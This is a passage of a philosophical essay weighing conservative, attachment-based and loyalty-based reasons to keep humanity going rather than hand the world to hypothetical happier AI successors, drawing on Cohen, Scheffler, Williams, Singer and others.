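Sensory pleasure is another counterexample to the principle as stated above. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody has a reason to keep the one they are having when a slightly better one is available. Cohen could narrow the principle to things that deserve to be cherished, since his argument began from those. This would exclude sensations such as a tingle in the foot, and most people would agree that human life includes many things worth cherishing. But "worth cherishing" is already close in meaning to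 "worth keeping", so the narrower principle would explain less.

Nebel's remaining cases concern things we have lost. Suppose we had a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could get the lost original back by destroying it. Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so. Or suppose All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and we can reverse all this the next day. Cohen would surely want to reverse it. But his principle gives us no reason to restore the old All Souls, and it gives us a reason to keep the new one if it still has some value.

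Quigley notices a flaw in these examples. Aristotle's book is plausibly worth more than the imitation, and the old All Souls more than the record label, so a maximizer would also restore them. A proper test would use a replacement at least as valuable as the original. Even then, Quigley thinks a conservative should feel some pull towards the original. He reports that Cohen accepted that his view favours keeping the replacement once it exists, but saw this as a shortcoming. The shortcoming is serious for the woman who refuses, because her reason would last only until the successors had replaced us. After that, the principle would favour keeping them over bringing humans back.

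### Whether a consequentialist can explain the same cases

Even where Cohen's principle gives the right answer, it may not be needed. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are, and some are also pluralists, who think there are several kinds of value. A pluralist can say that All Souls has a kind of value that no new college could have, because no new college could have its history. Replacing it might improve teaching or research but still reduce the total value in the world, because that unique value would be lost. On this account, we only need to count every kind of value, including those that are easy to overlook, without adding a bias towards existing things.

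*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) develops this reply, arguing that consequentialists can explain many cases like Cohen's by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. But it grants that we may have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote their value, which would bring back some of what Cohen wanted.

The two explanations have different implications for AI successors. If losing humanity would be bad because human life has a unique kind of value, Shiller can reply that the successors would have unique kinds of value too, and perhaps more of them. Cohen's principle counters this reply, at least up to a point, because the successors, whatever their unique qualities, don't yet exist.

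O'Brien's Mirrored Histories case, which Quigley describes, is meant to separate the two explanations. Time stretches back and forward without limit, and there are two possible histories of a single valuable thing:

- *Destruction.* The thing has always existed, and at a certain moment it ceases to exist.
- *Creation.* The thing has never existed before that moment, but it comes into existence then and lasts forever.

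The very same thing exists for equally long in both histories, so both contain whatever unique value it has. A pluralist who counts only the value present in each history therefore cannot distinguish them. Cohen's principle distinguishes them because the thing exists whichever history we choose, and only one of them includes its destruction. If we have reason to prefer Creation, and no other explanation for that preference works, then the bias towards existing things has some support of its own.

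I might instead prefer Creation for a selfish reason, because I picture myself at the moment when the thing appears or disappears and want to have it from then on. O'Brien answers by changing the cases so that the chooser has the thing for a whole lifetime either way. In Creation, it now appears just before the chooser becomes conscious, and in Destruction, it disappears just after the chooser loses consciousness. Quigley accepts that this and O'Brien's other replies isolate the intuition.

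A more general preference for the future might survive that change. People usually want pleasures ahead of them and pains behind them, and may apply this preference to a history they are supposed to judge from outside. A consequentialist could also count the destruction of a valuable thing as bad beyond the value it removes. That would explain the preference for Creation, but it would concede most of what Cohen argued for.

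Quigley's own objection is that the isolated intuition is too weak. Cohen said that every sane person has the conservative disposition to some degree. But we have no reason to question the sanity of someone who sees no difference between the two histories because they think only how long the thing exists matters. So this intuition probably isn't the only thing that makes nearly everyone reluctant to trade in what they have. Cohen seems to have had doubts too, since he wrote that a reworked version of the essay would put less emphasis on particular things that exist now.

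Mirrored Histories is therefore modest evidence that some people care about preservation in a way that pluralism can't capture. It doesn't show that this concern is strong enough to outweigh the benefit of successors who would live much better than we do.

### What Cohen leaves out

Cohen remained a socialist, and his conservatism doesn't protect injustice. It applies to things that have value, and injustice has none, so nobody can use his principle to defend slavery on the ground that it already exists. McPherson reports that Cohen confined his conservative opinions to matters other than justice, and rejected political Conservatism because he thought it was committed to conserving injustice.

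Valuable things that came from injustice are a harder case. One solution Cohen mentioned is to give justice strict priority and consider other values only once its demands are met. But he doubted that he was so uncompromising himself. He wasn't sure we should regret the wonderful buildings and objects that earlier societies produced through gross injustice.

Eaton objects that Cohen underestimates how much of the existing world depends on injustice. Cohen accepted that people in "really lousy" neighbourhoods could welcome change, but Eaton asks who decides which neighbourhoods those are. In New York and London, planners and their allies among builders have often decided, and then destroyed poorer people's neighbourhoods. Eaton also notes that Cohen was willing to leave his own working-class neighbourhood in Montreal for Oxford.

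Cohen's principle covers only valuable things, so it gives no reason to keep the cruelty and grudges against outsiders that Shiller lists among human failings. A successionist could accept the principle and say that human life is, on the whole, bad. Someone who uses the principle to refuse a handover to AI successors therefore needs the premise that much of human life is good, not only that it exists. Shiller wouldn't deny that premise, since he argues only that other lives could be better.

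### Accepting the given

The idea that we should accept some things as given avoids many of these puzzles because it concerns a general attitude rather than a comparison between a thing and its replacement. Cohen thought that wanting mastery over everything was repugnant and, at the limit, insane. Quigley reports that one of Cohen's examples is a man who slowly replaces the organic parts of his body with artificial ones. But Cohen found the subject too deep to explore in the essay.

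McPherson explores the idea of accepting the given and thinks that it underlies the rest of Cohen's conservatism. For McPherson, the given includes the natural world, human nature and our own talents, as well as the institutions, art, religions and communities that earlier generations passed on. An existential conservative first looks for what is good in these things and is grateful for it, and only then asks how to improve them. McPherson contrasts this attitude with those of radical progressives, who measure the world against an ideal future, and people who want to return to a golden age. Both groups are likely to find the actual world disappointing. McPherson doesn't want us to accept evils, and thinks that people who appreciate what is good are better at reform, but sees the main benefit of this attitude as feeling at home in the world despite its suffering.

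The argument against mastery, which draws on the philosophers David Wiggins and Michael Sandel, is that mastery undermines itself. Our choices seem important because some things matter whether or not we choose them, and these limit what we may do. If we came to see everything as ours to remake, we would lose those limits, along with any reason to want one thing more than another. So appreciating what is there has to come before choosing.

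This is a good argument against someone who thinks that nothing matters except what we want. But Shiller believes that well-being matters whatever anyone wants, and the AI successors he describes are supposed to have more of it. He can accept limits on the will without accepting that one of those limits requires us to keep human beings.

Sandel's remarks about parents challenge Shiller more directly. Sandel objects to genetic engineering because good parents appreciate their children as gifts, not as products of their own will. Shiller's appeal to selecting the best possible child relies on the opposite idea. If Sandel is right, there is something wrong with designing our replacements to a specification, however happy they turn out to be. That would make design a bad way to have heirs, but it wouldn't show that humans must continue.

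Accepting the given can also favour handing over to AI successors. Cohen connects the idea with the Garden of Gethsemane, where Jesus asks God to take away his coming suffering, then submits to God's will and accepts his own death. If succession is inevitable, the same attitude might lead us to accept it peacefully, much as Sutton recommends.

McPherson also finds a conflict within Cohen's views. Cohen was a luck egalitarian: he thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck, including the luck of being born with fewer talents. McPherson thinks this view encourages constant dissatisfaction with the given, and would replace it with the view that everyone should have enough. Cohen could reply that he never meant we should accept everything that is given. But he would then need a way to tell which things to accept, and the attitude of acceptance alone doesn't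 provide one.

On Quigley's plainer reading of the idea, someone who is always looking for improvements may be less happy than someone content with what they have, even if the search usually succeeds. Contentment also depends on not constantly checking whether each thing is still the best available. For Quigley, this justifies our habit of becoming attached to things, and attachment is what connects Cohen's three strands. Breaking an attachment hurts, and that harm counts against replacing the thing.

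An impartial reasoner can accept all of this, as Quigley intends, by counting the pain of broken attachments along with the other harms. In the gentle version of succession, though, everyone keeps their home, friends and work until they die. The people who would have grown attached to these things later are never born, so they lose nothing. The only remaining harm is whatever distress the last generations feel about the end of a world they love.

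## Scheffler: reasons that come from attachment and from a continuing human future

Any distress the last generations felt would be about something. In his two lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) points out that an event after our deaths can upset us now only because the event itself matters to us. Someone who counts only the distress therefore leaves out the event that caused it.

On Scheffler's account, a person who values a thing believes that it is valuable, but she is also open to joy, worry or grief depending on how it fares, thinks those feelings are warranted, and treats facts about the thing as reasons to act. Someone can have the belief without the rest. In Quigley's example, a person who dislikes opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable without feeling the disappointment at its closing that he would feel if his favourite concert venue closed.

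Given this distinction, the woman who refuses the AI successors can agree that their pursuits would be valuable without valuing those pursuits herself, so her refusal needn't involve any mistake about how good their lives would be.

Valuing something also involves wanting to preserve it, and Scheffler thinks this connection is close to conceptual. It would be odd to claim to value a friendship and not mind whether it lasted past this afternoon. But the connection is between valuing a thing and *seeing* reasons to preserve it, and as several of his critics point out, someone might see reasons that aren't there.

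### Two ways for humanity to end

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that few people would shrug this off on the ground that they won't be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. He also expects that few would try to work out whether the destruction was good or bad on balance, although the answer isn't instantly obvious: the asteroid would end all love and creativity, but also all torture and oppression. That suggests we care about something besides getting the best outcome. (A consequentialist could reply that we jump straight to the answer, or that human existence has enormous value in itself. Scheffler finds neither reply very plausible, but he doesn't argue against them.)

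He thinks most people would feel profound dismay, and that it would change how they lived. A cure for cancer, for example, may be decades away, and even if a scientist found it tomorrow, it would help people only for a short time. Much engineering, political activism and institution-building has the same problem. Writers and scholars usually have an audience in mind, and it would soon be gone. People would probably want fewer children. Personal comforts would seem to be affected least.

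Scheffler points out that the scientist may never have expected to see the cure in her own lifetime. Her work doesn't seem pointless to her just because she will die before the cure is found, but it would if everyone else were going to die before then too. This is his answer to the objection that her reaction is ordinary good sense, since there is no point in pursuing a goal you know you can't reach.

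The asteroid also kills everyone we love, and our horror at that makes any other reaction hard to notice. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this scenario, so if it still dismays us, the reason can't be that our families die before their time. Nor can it be attachment to the people who will never be born, since they are nobody in particular. The scenario still affects some particular attachments, though, because nations and traditions come to an end.

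In the novel, people lose interest even in sex, and the government opens "national porn shops" hoping that fertility will return. Scheffler's argument doesn't depend on these details being right. He suggests that we think of a good life as one with a place in a chain of generations, and that without the chain we can't assume that reading a novel or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding.

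The infertile world closely resembles Shiller's gentle extinction. The main differences are that Shiller's last generations choose their situation and that they have successors.

### The afterlife conjecture

By "afterlife" Scheffler means the collective afterlife, the survival of other human beings after one's own death. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the published lectures, calls this state demoralization and holds that we can understand it independently of how people react to their own mortality.

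Everyone now alive will die before very long, and we don't treat that as a catastrophe. The infertile world differs only in that nobody new is born, yet people there face a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that in one respect the existence of strangers who aren't yet born matters more to us than our own survival. We can go on finding things worthwhile even though we know we will die, but perhaps we couldn't if we knew that humanity would die out.

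Scheffler doubts that much of the shock comes from a change in expectations. We grow up knowing that we will die and assuming that humanity won't, but he thinks people raised as the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. He grants some force to a selfish explanation, that the youngest people would grow old with nobody to produce food or run hospitals. But he does not find it credible that a supply of caregiver robots would let everyone face the end calmly.

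That last reply is a problem for Shiller's assumption that replacing ourselves would take comparatively little sacrifice. If the conjecture is right, company wouldn't be enough to keep the last humans from despair. People already alive could lose much of what makes life seem worthwhile to them, unless the successors could themselves supply the future those people need.

### How we would react, and what would still be worth doing

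The conjecture concerns people's reactions, and people can react badly to things that don't really threaten the value of what they do. Scheffler therefore separates three theses:

- *Attitudinal dependency.* If we lost confidence in the collective afterlife, many things would matter less to us.
- *Evaluative dependency.* Those things are valuable only if there really is a collective afterlife.
- *Justificatory dependency.* We are justified in attaching importance to them only if there really is one.

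Suppose an all-powerful being offers the people of the infertile world a choice between restoring humanity's future and taking a drug that makes them falsely believe it has one. Either would revive their interest in their work, but Scheffler expects us to regard the drug as a poor substitute, because our activities would then only seem to matter. So anyone who would react as the conjecture predicts probably also believes that value depends on humanity actually having a future.

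Scheffler accepts that they could still be wrong to believe this. He thinks that cancer research and efforts to keep a tradition alive really would lose their value, but he is less sure about other activities. If a historian lost heart over his planned research on Bulgarian military history, we might say that he was mistaken, or that he had discovered how much the value of his work had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

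Some things, such as relief from severe pain, would matter as much as ever because their importance doesn't depend on the future. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance too, although it draws on the friends' outside interests, which might be fading. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square wouldn't become pointless, because it already has no point outside the game.

### Whether value survives a slow extinction

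Many critics think the list of exceptions should be much longer. According to *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller 2023), the philosopher Susan Wolf replied to Scheffler that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present existence, and that this would motivate them to live worthwhile lives.

There is a lot to be said for this. People who sing in a choir this evening are doing something worthwhile whether or not anyone is alive in 2150. Someone working on a mathematical problem she will never solve may still be using her mind well. The last generation would also have new and serious things to do, such as looking after one another as the population shrank. And we might find a slow extinction disturbing for reasons unrelated to the value of our activities. For example, the last few people would be very lonely, and we may dislike the thought of the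 human story ending badly.

These points probably show that much of ordinary life would keep its value. But long-term projects and traditions would still be at risk, and they are a large part of what people live for. The critics can also accept that the end of humanity would itself matter to people. Scheffler notes that the importance of the collective afterlife is another exception to his pattern, because the afterlife would matter to people whether or not there was going to be one.

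Hiller also mentions that the philosopher Mark Johnston compares Scheffler's argument to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. The worry is that if each generation's activities get their value from the next generation, then the last generation's activities have none, and it is unclear where the value came from. Scheffler accepts that humanity will end someday. He discusses the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding, and guesses that such remote events don't trouble us because we hardly know how to think about billions of years. This may explain our lack of concern, but it doesn't justify it. Scheffler would do better to say that activities have some worth of their own and that a human future adds to it, which would bring him closer to Wolf.

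Hiller's own objection is to the claim that humanity's survival matters more to us than ours. Let *P* be the present generation living on indefinitely, and *F* be future generations continuing indefinitely. We now expect *F* without *P*, and we don't regard this as a catastrophe. The infertile world has neither, and we do regard that as a catastrophe. Hiller represents Scheffler's reasoning with invented values:

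- *P* and *F*: 11,000
- *F* without *P*: 10,000
- neither: 100

Losing *P* lowers the value by 1,000, and then losing *F* lowers it by another 9,900. These figures show that *F* matters far more than *P* only if the value of having both is the sum of their separate values. Suppose a traveller is crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. All the fruit together is worth 110, the oranges without the apples are worth 100, and no fruit is worth 0. The same reasoning would make the apples worth only 10, but the apples without the oranges might also be worth 100, because the traveller needs fruit of some kind. Perhaps people likewise need some long future, and depend on other people's future only because they can't have a long one of their own.

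Scheffler does describe a more direct choice, between dying sooner while humanity survives long after you and living longer as the only human left on Earth. He would choose the first without hesitation. But the second option also involves years of complete solitude, so we learn little about Hiller's question from his choice.

The objection works against the comparison, but it is weaker against the case for keeping humanity, which requires only that people now depend heavily on a human future. Hiller anticipates this and replies that if we would stop caring about future generations once we could live indefinitely ourselves, then we don't value them at the deepest level. That may be true, but people who can't live indefinitely still have good reason to protect the human future they depend on.

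### What the surveys can and can't tell us

How people would react is an empirical question, as Hiller stresses, but no experiment seems to test the conjecture directly. A good test might be to ask some participants to imagine the infertile world in detail, and then compare how worthwhile they and a control group find cancer research, choir practice and Monopoly. If the conjecture is right, those who imagined the infertile world should rate cancer research much lower than the control group does, and Monopoly only slightly lower or the same.

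Existing surveys ask a simpler question. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* asked people in the United States and China how they would judge human extinction in the next 100 years:

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, first study | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| US, second study | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

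In the second American study, participants also rated how bad it would be if humanity went extinct relatively soon, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 5.56. So humanity's survival does seem to matter to most people. But between a fifth and just over a quarter of each sample thought extinction would be neither good nor bad, which is a sizeable minority to leave out when Scheffler writes about what "we" would feel. (He says openly that he isn't making universal claims.)

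We also can't tell from these answers why people think extinction is bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes a view on which extinction is bad mainly because it would kill everyone now alive, so it isn't much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Someone with that view could call extinction extremely bad and still have no objection to an infertile world.

Religious belief might also make a difference. Scheffler limits his claims to people who don't expect to survive their own deaths. PsyPost reports that, in research led by Uri Lifshin, people who believe in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. Lifshin's explanation is that a scientific prediction of the end undermines nonbelievers' sense of immortality, while believers still expect to live on. This fits Scheffler's worry that belief in a personal afterlife may reconcile people too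 easily to the disappearance of life on Earth. It fits Hiller's suggestion equally well, since believers already expect a future of their own.

People's behaviour suggests less concern for future generations. Hiller cites a very large literature finding that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and thinks our treatment of the climate points the same way. Research on generativity points the other way. Generativity is the concern for later generations that the psychologist Erik Erikson thought people tend to develop as they age. Hiller also allows that consumer choices may not reveal people's deeper values. And people can depend on something while doing very little to protect it, and Scheffler's claim is mostly about dependence.

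### Four reasons to want a human future

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler looks for reasons to care about the future besides the amount of well-being at stake. He finds four kinds:

- *Reasons of interest.* The value of many of our activities depends on humanity surviving long after we are gone. Someone compiling a dictionary of a dying language has a reason to want there to be people who could use it.
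- *Reasons of love.* Many people love humanity itself, and the prospect of its destruction distresses them much as harm to a loved person would.
- *Reasons of valuation.* Most of what we value would disappear along with us. A person who values beautiful singing, family celebrations and good jokes has a reason to want them to continue.
- *Reasons of reciprocity.* Future people depend on us for their existence and for a habitable planet, and we depend on them for part of the value of what we do. A town that restores a forest gives later residents somewhere to walk, and they give the planting its point.

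Cohen's principle supports having descendants only indirectly, for the sake of things that already exist. Scheffler relies mainly on this indirect support. All four of his reasons come from things that living people already care about.

The book's last chapter explains why he calls this conservatism. The argument is short:

1. To value something is, in part, to be attached to it.
2. Attachment requires acquaintance.
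3. Nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed.
4. So we can't value things that have never existed in the way we value things that do.

A mother may hope for a third child, but she can't love that child the way she loves the two she has. She can value the hope, because it already exists. Scheffler therefore thinks that a preference for existing things is part of valuing anything. If so, that would help explain why Cohen found some conservatism in every sane person.

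Scheffler's conservatism applies directly only to things that exist or have existed, but many of these, such as languages and religions, survive only if new people take them up. And since humans have always invented new ways of living, preserving humanity means preserving that inventiveness too. Scheffler isn't asking later generations to live as we do, so he avoids the complaint that conservatives want to impose today's values forever. But he then needs to say which changes would continue humanity and which would end it.

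### Where Scheffler departs from Cohen

Cohen thinks a valuable thing gives us a reason to keep it simply by being the particular valuable thing it is, while Scheffler thinks the reason also depends on someone valuing it. Nebel calls Scheffler's view attitudinal conservatism, and thinks it can deal with several of the cases that troubled Cohen. People who value a chalk drawing partly because it won't last needn't see any reason to make it permanent. We don't usually become attached to individual sensations, so we are free to exchange one for a better one. If All Souls changed beyond recognition overnight, its fellows would still be attached to the old college and not yet to the new one, so they would have a reason to change it back.

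This slightly strengthens the position of the woman who refuses, because her reason wouldn't become a reason to keep the successors as soon as they had replaced us. Attachments form and fade slowly, so a survivor who remembered human life could have reason to want it back. But the survivors would die too, and after that nobody would have this reason unless the successors had become attached to us.

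A drawback of Scheffler's view is that, unlike Cohen's, it gives no reason to want humans kept if you are a visitor from another planet who doesn't value humanity, or a successionist who has stopped valuing it. Either might still have reasons to consider the feelings of people who do value humanity, but that is a weaker claim.

Nebel raises the same difficulty with more ordinary examples. He doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or other people's children, but he thinks he has some reason to preserve them. Harm to the people who do value them can't always explain this reason. Suppose you lose something you value, then gain something you value more and end up very slightly better off. Nebel thinks he should still prevent the loss if he easily can, even though you benefit overall.

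Nebel thinks we also have reason to preserve things that nobody values, such as a great work of art with no admirers, or planets and stretches of wilderness that no human has encountered. A further problem is that many people value parts of their heritage that disappeared before they were born. If their attachment is actually to their thoughts about those things, then someone else could be just as attached to thoughts about the future, and it becomes hard to see why existing things should have any priority.

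Nebel presents most of these cases as signs that Scheffler's account is incomplete, so we could accept the account and add another principle. Quigley doubts that a theory of conservatism needs to cover them. Cohen set out to explain a disposition that nearly everyone has, and concern for distant planets isn't an everyday intuition. Most people with that disposition happily eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a much stronger claim to matter for their own sakes than a planet or a painting does. In any case, many people value human life, and the difficulty is what to say to those who don't.

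### Whether Scheffler describes our concern or justifies it

A utilitarian can argue that Scheffler hasn't offered a real alternative to the impartial view. Hiller cites Hilary Greaves's view that Scheffler's arguments, at their best, depart less from classical utilitarianism than Scheffler thinks.

The first complaint is that he describes our concern for the future without justifying it. If someone asks why we should worry about future generations and we answer that we love humanity, they will just ask why we should love humanity, since loving it already includes worrying about its future. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler similarly asks of the lectures why the collective afterlife itself matters to us.

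Scheffler could answer that we don't usually demand this kind of justification. If a man's friend is in hospital, their friendship is a good reason to visit her. It is more than a fact about his psychology, and he doesn't first need a principle showing that she deserves visits more than the patient in the next bed. The impartial view has a similar gap, because a utilitarian still has to explain why anyone should act on a ranking of possible populations.

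This answer works only when the object of the attachment is worth valuing. Loyalty to a vicious gang isn't a good reason for action, however strongly the members feel it. So Scheffler still needs the premise that human life is worth valuing, but not that it is worth more than the successors' lives. This makes his position much easier to defend than the claim that human values are the best available.

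The second complaint is that if reasons of interest rest on our own lives going better when humanity has a future, they are reasons of self-interest, and it seems grotesque to dwell on them when the happiness of an enormous number of future people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading and says we have an interest in future generations partly because they already matter to us. But then reasons of interest seem redundant, because reasons of love and valuation already cover people who matter to us. If the claim is instead that future people matter regardless of our attachment to them, utilitarians already say that.

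The complaint seems right for some activities. Cancer research is valuable because of the patients it will help, so the scientist's reason to want a future comes down to concern for them. But the dictionary's compiler wants readers because a dictionary without them has lost much of its point, and she can want this without loving whoever they turn out to be or thinking about her own satisfaction. Reasons of interest therefore add something in scholarship, the arts and religion, but probably not much in medicine.

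A utilitarian may still insist that we love humanity and enjoy working for its future because future people matter and we are decent enough to recognise this. Whether this is right makes little practical difference when the alternative to a human future is an empty one, since Scheffler and the utilitarian both want humanity to survive, but it matters a great deal when the alternative is a world of happier AI successors. If our love of humanity is only a response to the importance of well-being, we should be willing to transfer it to whoever has more well-being, as Shiller wants, but not if it is more like love for a person. Scheffler hasn't proved that it is, but the utilitarian explanation makes our love of humanity look oddly unlike most other love.

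### Contentment with what is ours

Quigley (2024) keeps Scheffler's idea that conservatism comes from attachment, but bases attachment on familiarity rather than acquaintance. Familiarity comes in degrees and grows with time and attention. We can become familiar with a house by living in it for years, or with a car by spending a few weeks rebuilding its engine. Familiarity can also outlast its object, since a person may know her childhood home intimately long after its demolition. Quigley also sees no reason to require that the object have independent value, since Cohen's attachment to his worn-out eraser seems to be the same kind of thing as attachment to a fine painting.

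A person can even be familiar with something that has never existed. Suppose someone has spent many years designing a dream home, down to the decor. Quigley thinks it would be better to build her that house than a very different one that is slightly more valuable, even if she would eventually prefer the other. He accepts that this means there is no strict line between what exists and what doesn't. In practice the bias still mostly favours existing things, because what we imagine tends to keep changing.

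Successionists could also appeal to attachment. An engineer who has spent a career imagining worthy successors in detail might be attached to them much as the woman who refuses is attached to humanity, and would then have the same kind of reason to create them. But few people are attached to successors in this way, while billions are attached to some part of human life.

Quigley also objects that Scheffler never justifies conservatism. Even if a bias towards existing things is part of valuing, we might be able to train ourselves to have less of it, and we should know whether that would be a good idea. Quigley defends the bias by appealing to contentment, an argument he finds in Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone always ready to exchange her husband for a similar man with slightly better qualities would miss much of what is good about being married. Those who dislike this appeal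 to happiness can say instead that accepting some things as given is a virtue.

Quigley points out that the contentment defence can't rest on the claim that accepting too many improvements makes people unhappy, because anyone who turns down an improvement for that reason has already made the comparison that contentment requires us to avoid. This limits the defence's use against succession, since Shiller has already made the comparison and the woman who refuses has heard it. She can reply that people who would trade humanity for anything better could never feel at home in human life. But if the offer comes only once, a maximizer can agree that contentment is a good habit and ask her to make a single exception.

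## Preferring one's own kind

When a maximizer asks the woman who refuses the successors to make a single exception, she can drop her appeal to contentment and say that humans are her own kind and she is on their side. This is probably the answer opponents of successionism give most readily. Like Cohen's personal valuing, it depends on a relation to oneself, but it isn't conservatism about value.

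Unlike conservatism, loyalty doesn't start from the premise that its object is valuable. A man can stand by his brother while admitting that his brother is nothing special, and someone could side with humanity while suspecting that humans are mediocre as intelligent creatures go. Loyalty to humanity also gives no reason to save a painting from being replaced by a finer one, unless the painting matters to people. But it can directly favour people who will exist only if humanity continues, which Cohen's principle can't do. Someone loyal to humanity may want there to be more humans, much as a family wants grandchildren.

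### The argument from family

Nina Panickssery puts the case in terms of relatives. She would not have her family killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and her preference for humans over AI successors is of the same sort. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she isn't proposing one. Her complaint is that successionists leave no room for the preference at all. (If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.)

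You can prefer your own cousin to a stranger while knowing that the stranger is kinder, and without expecting the stranger's family to share your preference. Panickssery's preference for humans is similar, so a successionist who proves that the successors would live better hasn't contradicted anything Panickssery believes.

But killing or sterilizing people against their will is wrong even when they are strangers, so part of our reaction to her example has nothing to do with family. In the gentle version of succession, nobody is killed or sterilized against their will. A closer comparison would be a couple deciding whether to have a biological child or build an artificial one who would have a better life. Many couples would choose the biological child, but that choice is far less obvious than refusing to trade in a living cousin.

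We have also usually spent years with our relatives, whereas almost all humans are strangers to us. And people come to love adopted children, so they might come to love artificial ones.

Panickssery says that biology hardwired her preference. That can't justify it, since people may also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, which decent people try to restrain. The justification depends on whether someone still endorses the preference after thinking about it. Most people do endorse loving their families, but it's less clear whether they would endorse preferring their species.

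### Goals without a justification

Some opponents of successionism add that people are entitled to their goals without having to justify them objectively. If a woman wants her grandchildren to inherit the world, proof that someone else would make better use of it doesn't oblige her to give it up, just as proof that another family would enjoy her house more doesn't oblige her to move out.

There is something right about this, since successionists can't go on justifying their own basic values forever either.

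But everyone has this entitlement, including any engineer who wants to build AI successors and any successors that want the whole universe. If nobody has to justify a goal to anyone else, the most powerful party will get what it wants, and that may not be us. To avoid this, we need a rule about what people may do to one another in pursuit of their goals. With such a rule, the claim works well against anyone who would impose succession on people who don't want it, but not against Shiller, who wants people to choose it.

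If loyalty to humanity is only a bare goal of hers, the woman also has no argument to offer an undecided neighbour. To persuade him, she needs it to be a reason he can recognise too.

### Williams and the well-meaning aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2008) defends loyalty to humanity as a reason of this kind. He argues that people can put humans first simply because humans are more important *to us*, without believing, as critics often assume they must, that humans are important to the universe. Williams thinks that nothing is important to the universe, because there is no cosmic point of view. People who despair because the Earth is tiny are making the same mistake as people who think God made the stars for us, since both imagine that human importance can be measured on a cosmic scale.

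Williams's critics reply that a preference with no further reason behind it is just a prejudice, like racism. He answers that few racists have treated race as a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or character, which were false and served their own interests. But we do treat "It's a human being" as a reason in itself. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking about their abilities, so there is no false theory for a critic to expose. Williams admits that this doesn't prove that the preference is innocent.

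He makes the same demand of his critics. Peter Singer, his main target, thinks killing a person is especially serious because of properties such as self-awareness and rationality, not because of species. Singer then has to explain why those properties matter. He could answer that we care about them, but we also care about human beings. He could instead answer that the world is simply better for containing them, but that relies on the cosmic point of view again. Successionists who want the universe to contain more intelligence likewise have to explain why intelligence matters.

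Williams then imagines aliens arriving. We would fight them if they intended to kill us, so he makes them reasonable and benevolent, with much more experience than we have of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, and therefore plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and of as much of our culture as necessary.

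Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and Williams expects the utilitarians to be among the collaborators. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to one's species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already rely on this idea whenever we give humans special consideration. We have never needed to state it explicitly, because no other creature on Earth can make the same appeal for its own species. AI successors who could argue with us about their place in the world would change that.

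The collaborators may say they follow moral principles that any rational being, including the aliens, could accept. Williams replies that such principles might only require the two species to leave each other alone. But the aliens might study our history and conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. A collaborator who felt reluctant at this point could not be sure that the reluctance wasn't another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

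He meant this as a warning about what a certain style of moral thinking could lead to, and Shiller holds more or less the view he warned about.

### Singer's and Savulescu's replies

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's answer to Williams's question: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing us. But he accepts that if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should overrule our tribal instincts.

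Singer's reply assumes that we can work out what is right before considering anyone's loyalties. But we usually think that loyalties help determine what is right. A man who visits his friend in hospital, for example, isn't putting his side ahead of what is right. Singer's reply works only if loyalty to humanity is more like loyalty to a race than like loyalty to a friend.

Savulescu has more trouble with the aliens. He imagines a superior being who tries to kill a human for the sake of a better world, and defends resistance by appealing to self-interest, which he thinks can make it rational to abandon a moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether universal morality could justify resisting. Self-interest offers even less reason to resist a gentle succession, where nobody's life is in danger. On that kind of choice, Savulescu writes that we might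 have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line."

Savulescu also denies that racism and loyalty to humanity have different structures. Racists could drop their theories about intelligence and treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats being human. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, not how they must work. That is true, but Savulescu has the stronger argument. A racist who said "he's one of us" and gave no further reason would be no better than one with a theory, so the absence of a false theory can't be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable.

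Singer and Savulescu call preference for one's own species speciesism, and argue that species is as arbitrary a basis for concern as race. Savulescu points out that species membership depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't much mind, so he concludes that we don't care about species. Grau thinks this shows only that we don't care about species in the biologist's sense. In the everyday sense, the silicon neighbours would still be human beings, since they would have lived as our friends and relatives all along. This seems right, and it makes the charge of arbitrariness much harder to defend. But it also means that someone loyal to humanity can't exclude AI successors merely because of what they are made of.

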